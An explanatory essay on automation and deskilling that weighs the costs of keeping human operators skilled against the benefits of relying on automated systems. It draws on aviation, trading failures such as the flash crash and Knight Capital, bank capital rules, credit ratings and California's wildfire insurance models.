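Passport errors are frequent enough to count, but nobody knows how often an underwriter or a catastrophe model misjudges a once-in-200-years storm. People who hand over part of a job completely will also lose the skill to do it, and so the manual fallback. Passing the work back and forth would preserve the skill, but that is safe only where the person and the machine are about equally good at the work.

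### Does a required signature produce a review?

Many rules require a person to make or review the final decision in an automated process. A California law passed in 2024, SB 1120, lets only clinicians deny care as medically unnecessary. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. According to the World Economic Forum piece, regulators have made clear that a token review doesn't satisfy the European rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the evidence.

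A signature proves that a case reached a person, but not that the person read it. Time per case is a simple way to check. Suppose a reviewer signs 400 denials in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the reviewer can have read at most 42 of them, or about one in ten. Some files may need only a glance, as an insurer could object, but the insurer should be able to identify them.

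Overturn rates are harder to interpret. A reviewer who reverses one denial in 100 may be finding every mistake the software makes, or only a tenth of them. Appeals have a similar limit. If 1,000 people receive a denial, 20 appeal and 16 win, the insurer has lost 80% of the appeals, but that rate may not hold for the 980 people who never appealed. To estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss, the insurer could give a random sample of files to a second reviewer who sees neither the software's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision.

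Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise bad systems. An agency can answer complaints about faulty software by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The objection is strong when an agency has never tested whether its officials catch errors. Requiring a human decision may still do some good without careful review, because it gives people someone to question and limits how fast an organisation can refuse them. These are reasons to have a person in the process, but they don't make an inaccurate system acceptable.

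The EU's AI Act goes further than most such rules. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems and specifically mentions automation bias as something overseers should stay alert to. Judging by Skitka's training experiment, overseers who know about this bias may question doubtful recommendations more often but still miss cases the system never flagged.

The World Economic Forum piece proposes that the rules should require operators to show they can override the system and to practise regularly without it. Regulators have some time to consider this, because an amendment to the Act has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

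## When is it reasonable to accept the cost?

Independent estimates, second reviews and regular practice without the automation all take up working time. An organisation may decide that these are not worth the money, keep the automation, and let its operators lose some skill. This can be the right decision, because automation that erodes its operators' skills may still do far less harm than people working without it.

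### A worked comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working by hand make a serious error in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and that automation fails in 1 of 100,000. A skilled operator recovers from 90% of the automation's failures before they do harm, and a deskilled operator from 50%. Each error or failure that nobody corrects costs $100 million.

| Arrangement | Harm per task | Expected loss per task |
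|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Automation with a skilled operator | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 |
| Automation with a deskilled operator | 1 in 200,000 | $500 |
| Automation with no recovery at all | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 |

Deskilling makes the remaining harm five times worse, but that is still only one-twentieth of the harm from manual work. If the only alternative is doing the task by hand, the organisation should accept the deskilling.

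An airline can usually keep the automation and pay for practice. Skilled operators prevent four more harmful failures per million tasks than deskilled ones, so if a failure costs $100 million, keeping the skill is worth $400 per task. For a crew that makes 300 flights a year, that comes to $120,000, enough for a good deal of simulator time. Suppose instead that the automation sorts insurance claims with the same failure rates, but a typical mistake costs $10,000. Keeping the skill is then worth four cents per claim, or $200 a year for a reviewer who handles 5,000 claims. The insurer has much less reason than the airline to restore lost skill, even if the reviewer has lost as much as the pilots.

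*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) divides expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the severity of the harm. Better engineering reduces failures, a skilled operator stops some of them from causing harm, and a cap on losses limits how severe the harm is. An organisation that gives up on operator skill can still spend money on better engineering and on capping losses.

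Keeping the skill is worth less as the automation improves. If the automation in the example failed once in a million tasks, keeping the skill would be worth only $40 per task. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of a firm whose workers step in when AI fails, also finds that the firm has less incentive to maintain the skill as the AI improves.

Yet keeping the skill also becomes harder. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) calculates what share of cases people must work through themselves, instead of approving the AI's answer, to maintain their current skill. The share is 75% in software development, assuming the AI fails in 30% of cases, and 92% in radiology, assuming it fails in 10%. At those shares, automation would save little time. Bauer assumes, however, that when people don't do the work themselves, they learn only from the AI's failures. A simulator can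 produce failures on demand, so the true shares are probably lower where good simulators exist.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much practice to give its staff. The organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses, so it can't save money at other people's expense. In the paper's example, the checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time.

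| Simulated result | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed during interruptions, on average | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Errors missed overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the stronger checker, the organisation stops all routine practice. It misses many more errors during interruptions but fewer overall, and its total costs are lower. With practice and training unchanged, the stronger checker would lead to more missed errors only if it were out of action more than about 40% of the time.

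The organisation could also require that staff be able to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption, which would add about 15% to its costs with the stronger checker. Or it could tell staff to be more suspicious during an interruption. If they wrongly flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, without extra training. This would suit a software team that can delay its changes, but an aircraft on approach can't wait while the crew looks into false alarms.

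### What would reverse the result?

In the worked example, automation with a deskilled operator would do as much harm as manual work if it failed once in 5,000 tasks, 20 times as often as assumed. An organisation would need good records of many tasks to notice that. After n tasks without a failure, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Showing that automation fails less than once in 100,000 tasks therefore takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure. A large claims department can process that many, but a catastrophe model can be tested against only one hurricane season a year.

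The tasks also have to be comparable. If pilots use the autopilot in calm weather and fly by hand in conditions it can't handle, the autopilot will have a better record than the pilots even if it is no better at flying.

The example also assumes that an automation failure does as much harm as a human error. If the failure did more than 20 times as much harm, manual work would be safer. This is plausible in trading, where a person who mistypes an order makes one bad trade but a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times. It is also plausible when the same flaw affects many firms at once.

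Finally, the operator might make things worse. Suppose a deskilled operator takes over unnecessarily once in 1,000 tasks and causes serious harm on one in ten of those occasions. That adds 100 harmful errors per million tasks to the five that the operator fails to prevent, making the total slightly worse than for manual work. Unsupervised automation would then be safest, at ten harmful errors per million tasks.

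### Aviation's accident record

Airlines have automated their cockpits heavily, and flying is now very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the past two decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%. Other improvements have more than made up for any harm caused by pilots' loss of hand-flying precision.

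This is good evidence against returning to manual cockpits, but it does not justify cutting pilots' training. The pilots in these figures trained regularly and passed licence checks, and accident statistics leave out the failures that crews handled safely. Nobody knows how the safety record would look if airlines had let manual skills disappear.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from automation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology.

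| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 (last figure shown) |
| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (last figure shown) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

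The figures for the two oldest generations come from earlier periods, when much besides the cockpit was different. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture. For example, teaching crews to communicate and share work better became standard practice at airlines in the 1980s. Flight Safety Foundation also credits industry-wide programmes, including work on runway safety.

Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, because both flew in the same decade under much the same rules. But third-generation jets include many old freighters, and all three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved this generation. A regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, a Boeing 747 freighter veered off a runway and hit a ground vehicle, and an engine separated from the wing of a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter, a failure that a more modern cockpit would not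 have prevented.

Airbus left out the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause. The 787 is a fourth-generation jet, but including the crash would probably add less than 0.01 to that generation's rate. Airbus also counts the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, so the two crashes in which MCAS pushed the nose down count against the less automated group. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison because its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

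The clearest benefit of automation is fewer accidents in which the crew loses control in flight. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fourth-generation airliners have a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents of this kind than third-generation ones, and had none in the past decade. Airbus attributes this to flight envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits whatever the pilot does with the controls.

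A 91% reduction is too large to dismiss, even with older aircraft in the comparison. But envelope protection mostly limits what pilots can do while they fly, whereas an autopilot flies for them, so its success is weak evidence about whether autopilots are worth the skills they erode. Envelope protection also doesn't prevent every loss of control. The crew of Flight 447 lost control of an Airbus A330, a fourth-generation jet, after the airspeed readings failed.

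### Limiting the loss in financial markets

A trader can't react in time to a program that places orders in milliseconds. Financial firms and exchanges therefore limit the damage a failure can do, without expecting an operator to catch it.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of how it began. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading became heavier, even if the heavy trading was a sign of panic.

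The market could not absorb that much selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that buy and resell contracts within the day never held more than 6,000 combined. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though one event can't prove it.

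Individual shares kept falling. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, and orders then moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* adds that trading firms' own safety thresholds made them pull back, which removed buyers as prices fell. A limit that protects one firm can therefore harm others, and a trading halt works best if it covers every venue.

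Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, argued for a more standardised system of brief trading halts in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Exchanges also cancelled trades afterwards. Nasdaq announced it would cancel those more than 60% away from the market price, which helped people who had sold at one cent but not those who had sold at half the market price.

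Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held an old, disused program, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated it. The program originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that kept count and never tested the program again. When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated the program, and it sent millions of orders without stopping. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

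Its staff had several chances to notice the problem. The system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff then saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring tool didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old program on those too.

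More attentive staff might have caught the error before the market opened. Once trading began, Knight lost about $10 million a minute and needed a safeguard that could act faster than a person. A US rule already required brokers to have pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it is a likely error or would take the firm over a set financial threshold. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it had them for some strategies in one trading group.

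Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not broadly consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

A kill switch, which disconnects a program or a whole firm from the market, is useful when a pre-trade limit fails. But if a person has to press it, safety again depends on an operator who may not be paying attention, or who may hesitate because disconnecting a healthy system is expensive. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect. A switch that trips automatically at a set loss avoids the hesitation, although someone still has to choose the loss figure and test that the switch works.

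### Capital for errors in the model

An insurer can't prevent a hurricane, but it can cap the cover it sells in one area and hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before policyholders go unpaid. Banks hold capital against trading losses for a similar reason. A firm that holds extra capital in case its model is wrong accepts that nobody may find the error in time.

In an invented example, a model estimates an insurer's once-in-200-years loss at $300 million, and the insurer holds exactly that much capital. If the model understates the loss by a third, the true figure is $450 million and the insurer is $150 million short. Holding the extra $150 million at 6% a year would cost $9 million annually. Employing several experienced underwriters who could challenge the model would cost less, but they might not find the flaw.

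The extra capital a bank holds in case a model is wrong should not depend on that model. The spreadsheet error at JP Morgan halved the volatility in a model of trading losses. If a bank sets its capital at a fixed multiple of such a model's output, the same error reduces the capital just when the bank needs more.

A bank can partly correct for this by comparing the model's forecasts with actual trading results, and holding more capital if losses exceed the forecasts too often. It gets about 250 daily results a year. An insurer would need centuries to test a forecast of a once-in-200-years loss this way, so it has to base the extra capital on judgement or on a simple total, such as the value of the property it covers along one coast.

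When a firm holds capital against failures, its owners bear the losses, but the failures are no smaller. Knight's loss caused it significant capital problems, and its parent company merged with another trading firm less than a year later.

### Near-perfect automation and unprepared operators

If automation handles every ordinary problem, operators get hardly any practice and face only the unusual ones. Bainbridge worried most about operators who had never done the work by hand. According to Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, when such operators fail, managers blame human error and automate more of the job, which leaves the next operators even less prepared.

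Even people who learned the work without automation may lose some of their skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel, to find growths that can become cancerous. After they began using it, the share of examinations without AI in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to Bauer, each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the decline. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

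The worked example already allows for unprepared operators, because the automation does a tenth of the harm of manual work even if nobody recovers from any failure. The objection also assumes that more practice would help with the failures that remain. Suppose those failures are so difficult that skilled operators recover from only 20% of them and deskilled operators from 10%. Keeping the skill is then worth $100 per task instead of $400. Extreme failures may therefore be a better reason to limit losses than to train everyone more.

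The objection is much stronger when one failure could destroy the organisation. An insurer that saves $5 million a year by trusting its model has made a bad decision if the model's first large error bankrupts the company, even if the average loss across many such insurers looks acceptable.

### Who bears the cost?

Moral hazard means taking undue risks because someone else will bear the cost if things go badly. Suppose, in the worked example, the company pays a quarter of the $100 million and passengers, neighbours or taxpayers bear the rest. Keeping the skill is still worth $400 per task in total, but only $100 to the company. If practice costs $250 per task, the company will save money by dropping it, even though practice prevents more harm than it costs.

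Gan and Gan found the same in their simulation. With a medium-quality checker, an organisation that bore all the harm caught 50% of errors when the checker first failed. One that bore 30% of the harm kept much less skill and caught 23%.

Morris, Maddalon and Miner, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, distinguish a company that passes its risks on to other people from an operator who passes them to the machine. They apply the second idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its safety driver had spent 36% of the drive watching a television show. They think the driver had come to feel safe enough to leave the risk to the car. This explains complacency reasonably well, but the pedestrian bore the risk without having any say in it.

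Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to keep operators skilled. This works less well when the harm would cost more than the company has, because bankruptcy limits what it pays. Even a company that pays in full may keep its operators less skilled than the public wants in an emergency, as Gan and Gan's simulation shows. A regulator that wants a minimum level of unaided performance therefore has to require it and test for it.

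Some safeguards create moral hazard. When exchanges cancelled trades after the flash crash, they rescued sellers who had set no minimum price and took away the buyers' gains. Traders who expect such a rescue have less reason to set a minimum price.

### Skill that is slow to rebuild

A company that cuts practice can restore the budget within a year, but the skill takes longer to return. Gan and Gan suppose that operators lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, operators need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that level. If an organisation has let its staff's skill fall to the required level, it will drop below that level before new training helps.

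Going back to manual work also becomes less attractive over time. The error rate of 1 in 10,000 in the worked example is for people who do the task by hand every day. After ten years of automation, their successors might make a serious error in 1 task in 1,000. Macroresilience concludes that the move to near-complete automation is almost impossible to reverse, because more automation always looks better than relying on people who have lost the skill.

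"Almost impossible" is too strong if an organisation keeps a few people in practice. US rules for nuclear plants already require something similar. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

Suppose an insurer paid for only one underwriter in twenty to practice pricing risks without the model, at $10,000 a year each. A department of 100 would spend $50,000 a year instead of $1 million and still have five people who could price a risk without the model and teach the others. This works in underwriting because most decisions can wait for a colleague. An airline can't do the same with its pilots, since whoever is on board when the automation fails has to fly the aircraft.

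## When does removing automation help?

An insurer whose underwriters can all still price a risk by hand could switch off its catastrophe model permanently. Few organisations go that far. More often, they stop using automation for one purpose but keep it for others, or they replace a complex model with a simpler rule. For example, a bank may use a risk model to manage its business even though the law forbids using that model to set the bank's capital. A simpler rule might cap an insurer's cover at a fixed share of its capital. This is still automation of a sort, but a person can check it with a calculator.

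Switching a model off ends reliance on it only if people have a working manual fallback. Underwriters who lose their model and have no method of their own will probably take last year's premiums and add something for inflation. Those premiums came from the model, so the firm still depends on an old version of it that nobody updates. The firm can check for this problem beforehand by having underwriters price old files without the model. If two underwriters price the same file at $20,000 and $60,000, the firm isn't ready to switch the model off.

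### Why airlines can't simply switch it off

Pilots can practice hand-flying because they can disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button. But the rules or the weather don't allow hand-flying on some parts of a flight.

Airliners mostly cruise between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Controllers used to keep aircraft in this band 2,000 feet apart vertically. Between 1997 and 2005, authorities cut the gap to 1,000 feet over the North Atlantic, Europe and the United States, which raised the number of usable levels from seven to thirteen. To fly at this spacing, an aircraft must have automatic altitude control and two independent systems for measuring altitude. US rules require newer aircraft to hold their level automatically to within 65 feet in smooth air. Casner's pilots held altitude well by hand, but they flew for short periods with a 300-foot margin, so their results don't show that a crew could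 meet this standard for eight hours.

If the automatic altitude control fails, the crew tell the controllers, who give the aircraft more room or send it to another level. This works for one aircraft at a time. If every crew flew by hand, controllers would have to go back to 2,000 feet between levels and lose six of the thirteen levels, or send much of the traffic below 29,000 feet, where jets burn more fuel.

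Fog limits the removal of automation more strictly. On an ordinary instrument approach, the pilots must see the runway or its lights by about 200 feet above the ground, or climb away. In thicker fog, the autopilot can land the aircraft if both the aircraft and the airport have the right equipment, in some cases when the pilots can see only 75 metres along the runway. An airliner landing at 140 knots covers that distance in about a second, so a pilot who looked up to land by hand would have no time to correct anything. Some airlines let pilots hand-fly landings in fog with a head-up display, but a computer still calculates where to steer. Without this automation, crews must wait or divert to another airport, and they carry fuel for this.

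On the newest jets, computers transmit the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces even when the autopilot is off. Removing all of this automation would require designing a different aircraft. Even after the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing limited MCAS rather than removing it. For airlines, removal therefore usually means switching off the autopilot for part of a flight, at a time the captain chooses.

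### Taking banks' own models out of the capital rules

Finance has gone further, because a regulator can forbid one use of a model without halting operations. The clearest case concerns operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, fines for misconduct and software failures like Knight Capital's.

From the mid-2000s, large banks could get permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk. The models had to estimate the annual loss that would be exceeded only once in 1,000 years. No bank has more than a few decades of records, and the largest losses tend to be unlike earlier ones.

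The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed withdrawing these models in March 2016. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' capital figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in them. The Committee finalised the reform the following year. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) added that capital for operational risk had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and poor controls are hard to predict with internal models. It also noted that banks have an incentive to minimise their measured risk when their own models determine their minimum capital.

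The best argument for removal is the bank's incentive to leave some errors alone. A bank that saves money when its model estimates a low risk has a reason not to correct an error that understates risk, and neither training nor a clearer display would change that. If the model no longer determines the bank's capital requirement, the error no longer reduces the capital the bank must hold. The bank can still use the model to decide which of its controls need work, where it wants the right answer.

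The replacement is a formula:

Operational risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures the bank's income. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The multiplier is ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8), where B is the component and L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. It equals one when L and B are the same.

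Take an invented bank with an indicator of €10 billion. Its component is €0.12 billion plus €1.35 billion, or €1.47 billion.

| Average annual operational loss | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €196 million | 1.24 | €1.82 billion |

Doubling the losses raises the required capital by only about a quarter. The formula also doesn't account for whether a bank has just repaired the control behind its worst losses, or has entered a dangerous business that hasn't lost money yet. Regulators may set the multiplier to one for every bank, as the EU and the UK have done, so that two banks with the same income hold the same capital even if one has lost ten times as much as the other. In exchange, the regulator gets a figure that the bank can't easily manipulate and that an outsider can recalculate.

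### A floor under the models that remain

The Committee let banks keep many of their models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, but it restricted some and set a floor for the results. Minimum capital depends on risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more. The total a bank calculates for these assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total from the regulators' standard method.

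Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €80 billion, which the bank may use. If a mistake then halves the models' figure to €40 billion, the floor stops the fall at €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 10%, the mistake lowers the bank's required capital by €0.75 billion, compared with €4 billion without the floor. The floor works even if nobody finds the error, but it gives no protection if the standard method also understates the risk.

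The Basel Committee reports that the operational-risk standard and the floor are in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. The EU has applied both since January 2025, phasing in the floor. The UK published its final rules in January 2026. They start on 1 January 2027, according to *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* by ORX, an industry association for operational risk. In its policy statement *PS1/26* (2026), the UK regulator, the PRA, repeats the Committee's complaint about a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights.

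The United States is acting later but plans to go further. A March 2026 proposal would remove the model-based "advanced approaches" from the capital rules and give the largest or most internationally active banks a single set of requirements, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). The rules were not yet final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

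A standard formula isn't necessarily stricter than the model it replaces. The law firm Debevoise (2026) reproduces the US agencies' estimates for the nine banking groups that would have to use the new formula. Their risk-weighted assets for operational risk would fall by 47%, from $1,745 billion under the advanced approaches to $927 billion under the new formula. But the advanced approaches mostly did not determine how much capital these banks needed. Once other planned changes are included, the capital they need for operational risk would rise by about 15%, from $113 billion to $130 billion.

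The US proposal also lets banks' own judgement affect their capital requirements in another way. A loan to a company gets a reduced risk weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system classes the borrower as investment grade, meaning fairly safe. The bank must use the same system for its business decisions and have it independently validated at least once a year. Both conditions make gaming harder, but the bank can still hold less capital whenever it rates a borrower just above the investment-grade threshold. Debevoise sees the provision as a way to draw on rating systems that banks built for the old approaches without putting their output directly into the capital calculation.

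### Striking credit ratings out of federal rules

A credit rating is an agency's judgement, much of it model-based, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors who buy on the rating alone rely on the agency for a judgement that investors used to make themselves. From 1975, US regulators encouraged this by letting financial firms satisfy certain rules with highly rated securities. After the ratings of many mortgage securities collapsed in the 2008 crisis, Congress used section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to order federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness.

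Regulators most often replaced credit ratings with a definition, according to Soroushian's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016). For example, a bank must decide for itself whether a borrower has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". Regulators also gave banks formulas for complex securities and told them to use the OECD's country risk classifications for government debt, although the OECD warns that these don't measure the same thing as a government's credit rating.

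A firm may still cite a rating to show that a security meets the definition, as long as it can justify doing so. A small bank with two people managing its investments probably has little other evidence to use. The new standards are also less precise. Earlier international rules sorted corporate bonds into four risk classes, and the US rules that followed had only one. As Soroushian points out, a bank then gets no regulatory benefit from holding safer bonds, which gives it a reason to buy riskier ones that pay more.

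Federal rules rely on credit ratings much less than before, and by 2016 the agencies had rewritten most of the rules that used them. But the changes didn't always reduce reliance on models. In 2023 the SEC removed ratings from Regulation M, which restricts trading around new share and bond issues, and Commissioner Lizarraga (2023) described the replacement as relying on credit risk models. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance*, lists the difficulty of finding a universally accepted alternative among the factors that shaped the agencies' choices.

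Investors, meanwhile, kept using ratings. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income*, searched bond funds' mandates, which set out what managers may buy. In the United States, the share of funds whose mandates referred to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. In Europe, it rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. Managers kept to these mandates closely. In corporate bond funds that promised investment-grade bonds, 96% of the assets had that grade.

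These figures count against the hope that investors would stop using ratings once regulators stopped requiring them. Baghai and colleagues suggest that ratings may still seem reliable for ordinary bonds, which suffered much less than mortgage securities did. Funds also compete for clients by promising limits that clients understand, and a rating is free, familiar and available for most bonds. But the figures don't prove that section 939A failed, because it never applied to private contracts and ratings were already spreading through mandates before the crisis. A mandate that mentions ratings doesn't prove over-reliance either, since a fund can restrict itself to investment-grade bonds and still analyse each one.

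The replacement for a rating matters at least as much as the rating's removal. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A doesn't bind, stopped using ratings for insurers' mortgage-backed securities from 2009. They hired the asset manager PIMCO, and later BlackRock, to model the losses instead. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. The new rule required capital for expected losses but almost no capital for worse outcomes, which probably explains most of the 81% drop.

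The reform had benefits too. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, but could also buy more low-rated ones at a large saving in capital. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that insurers short of funds were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

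### California's bar on wildfire models

California tried the simplest form of removal, a ban, and later reversed it. Home insurers there need the state's approval to change their premiums, and for decades they had to base the wildfire part of a premium on an average of past losses over at least 20 years instead of a catastrophe model. Every other state allowed models, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025).

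An average of past losses is easy to check, and an insurer can't tune it to justify a higher premium. But it rises only after a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's wildfire losses are $10 million a year for 19 years and $400 million in the twentieth. The average rises from $10 million just before the fire to $29.5 million just after it, although the hills are no more likely to burn than they were the year before. If the next two decades are quiet, the average falls back to $10 million when the bad year drops out. It also doesn't account for new houses at the edge of a forest, a drier climate, or a town that has cleared its brush.

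After the severe fires of 2017 and 2018, insurers became reluctant to cover the riskiest places. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new applications in May 2023. Many owners ended up with the FAIR Plan, the insurer of last resort.

The main weakness of California's bar on models was probably that it covered only premiums, which the state controlled. Insurers still controlled where to sell and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and they could use models for both decisions. If a model put the cost of covering a house at $6,000 a year and the permitted premium was $3,000, the insurer kept relying on the model and declined to cover the house.

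The bar on using models to set premiums was not the only problem for insurers. They also complained about slow approvals and about not being allowed to pass the cost of reinsurance on to customers, and rebuilding had become much more expensive. Florida has long allowed insurers to use hurricane models to set premiums, and insurers have failed or left there too.

California adopted new rules in December 2024 and began accepting wildfire models for review on 2 January 2025. Verisk, a data company, applied that day and Moody's applied the next (National Mortgage News, *California allows wildfire cat models, waits for insurance industry reaction*). After a six-month public review, the state cleared Verisk's model in July 2025 (Insurance Journal, *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model*, 2025). It had also cleared version 3.0 of Karen Clark & Company's model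 by 1 August (Musselwhite, *CDI completes review of KCC US Wildfire Model*, 2025), and Moody's announced on 4 August that version 2.0 of its model had passed (Moody's, 2025).

Insurers don't have to use a model. Those that do must sell more policies in areas where wildfire has made cover hard to find, until their market share there is at least 85% of their statewide share. An insurer with 10% of the state's market would need at least 8.5% of the market in those areas. Each premium change still needs approval. Mercury, Allstate and CSAA were the first insurers to plan filings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Department of Insurance expands coverage for Californians who need it most*.

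The sales condition addresses the shortage of cover but not over-reliance. A six-month review may catch a bad model, but it can't make an underwriter question a strange figure for one street three years later. Having three cleared models helps a little, because anyone who runs the same street through all of them can see how much their figures differ. California could also ask insurers to report the old 20-year average beside the model's figure and explain any large difference between the two. The average was a poor way to set premiums, but it would still be a useful check.

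### Do people do worse without the model?

When a model is removed, the people who take over may make more mistakes than it did. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared trained people with a simple statistical rule at predicting, for instance, whether a prisoner would break parole or how a student would do in training. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

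Later meta-analyses support this result. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Rules were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies and clearly worse in only 8, with little difference in the other 65. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found an advantage of about 13%.

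Rules have the advantage of consistency. A person may weigh the same facts differently on Monday and on Friday, and may give a vivid detail more weight than it deserves. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) shows that a useful rule can be very simple. In one example, judges predicted the grades of graduate students, and their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average. A formula that added up the same information with equal weights reached 0.60, and one with statistically fitted weights reached 0.57 when tested on students whose data had not been used to fit it.

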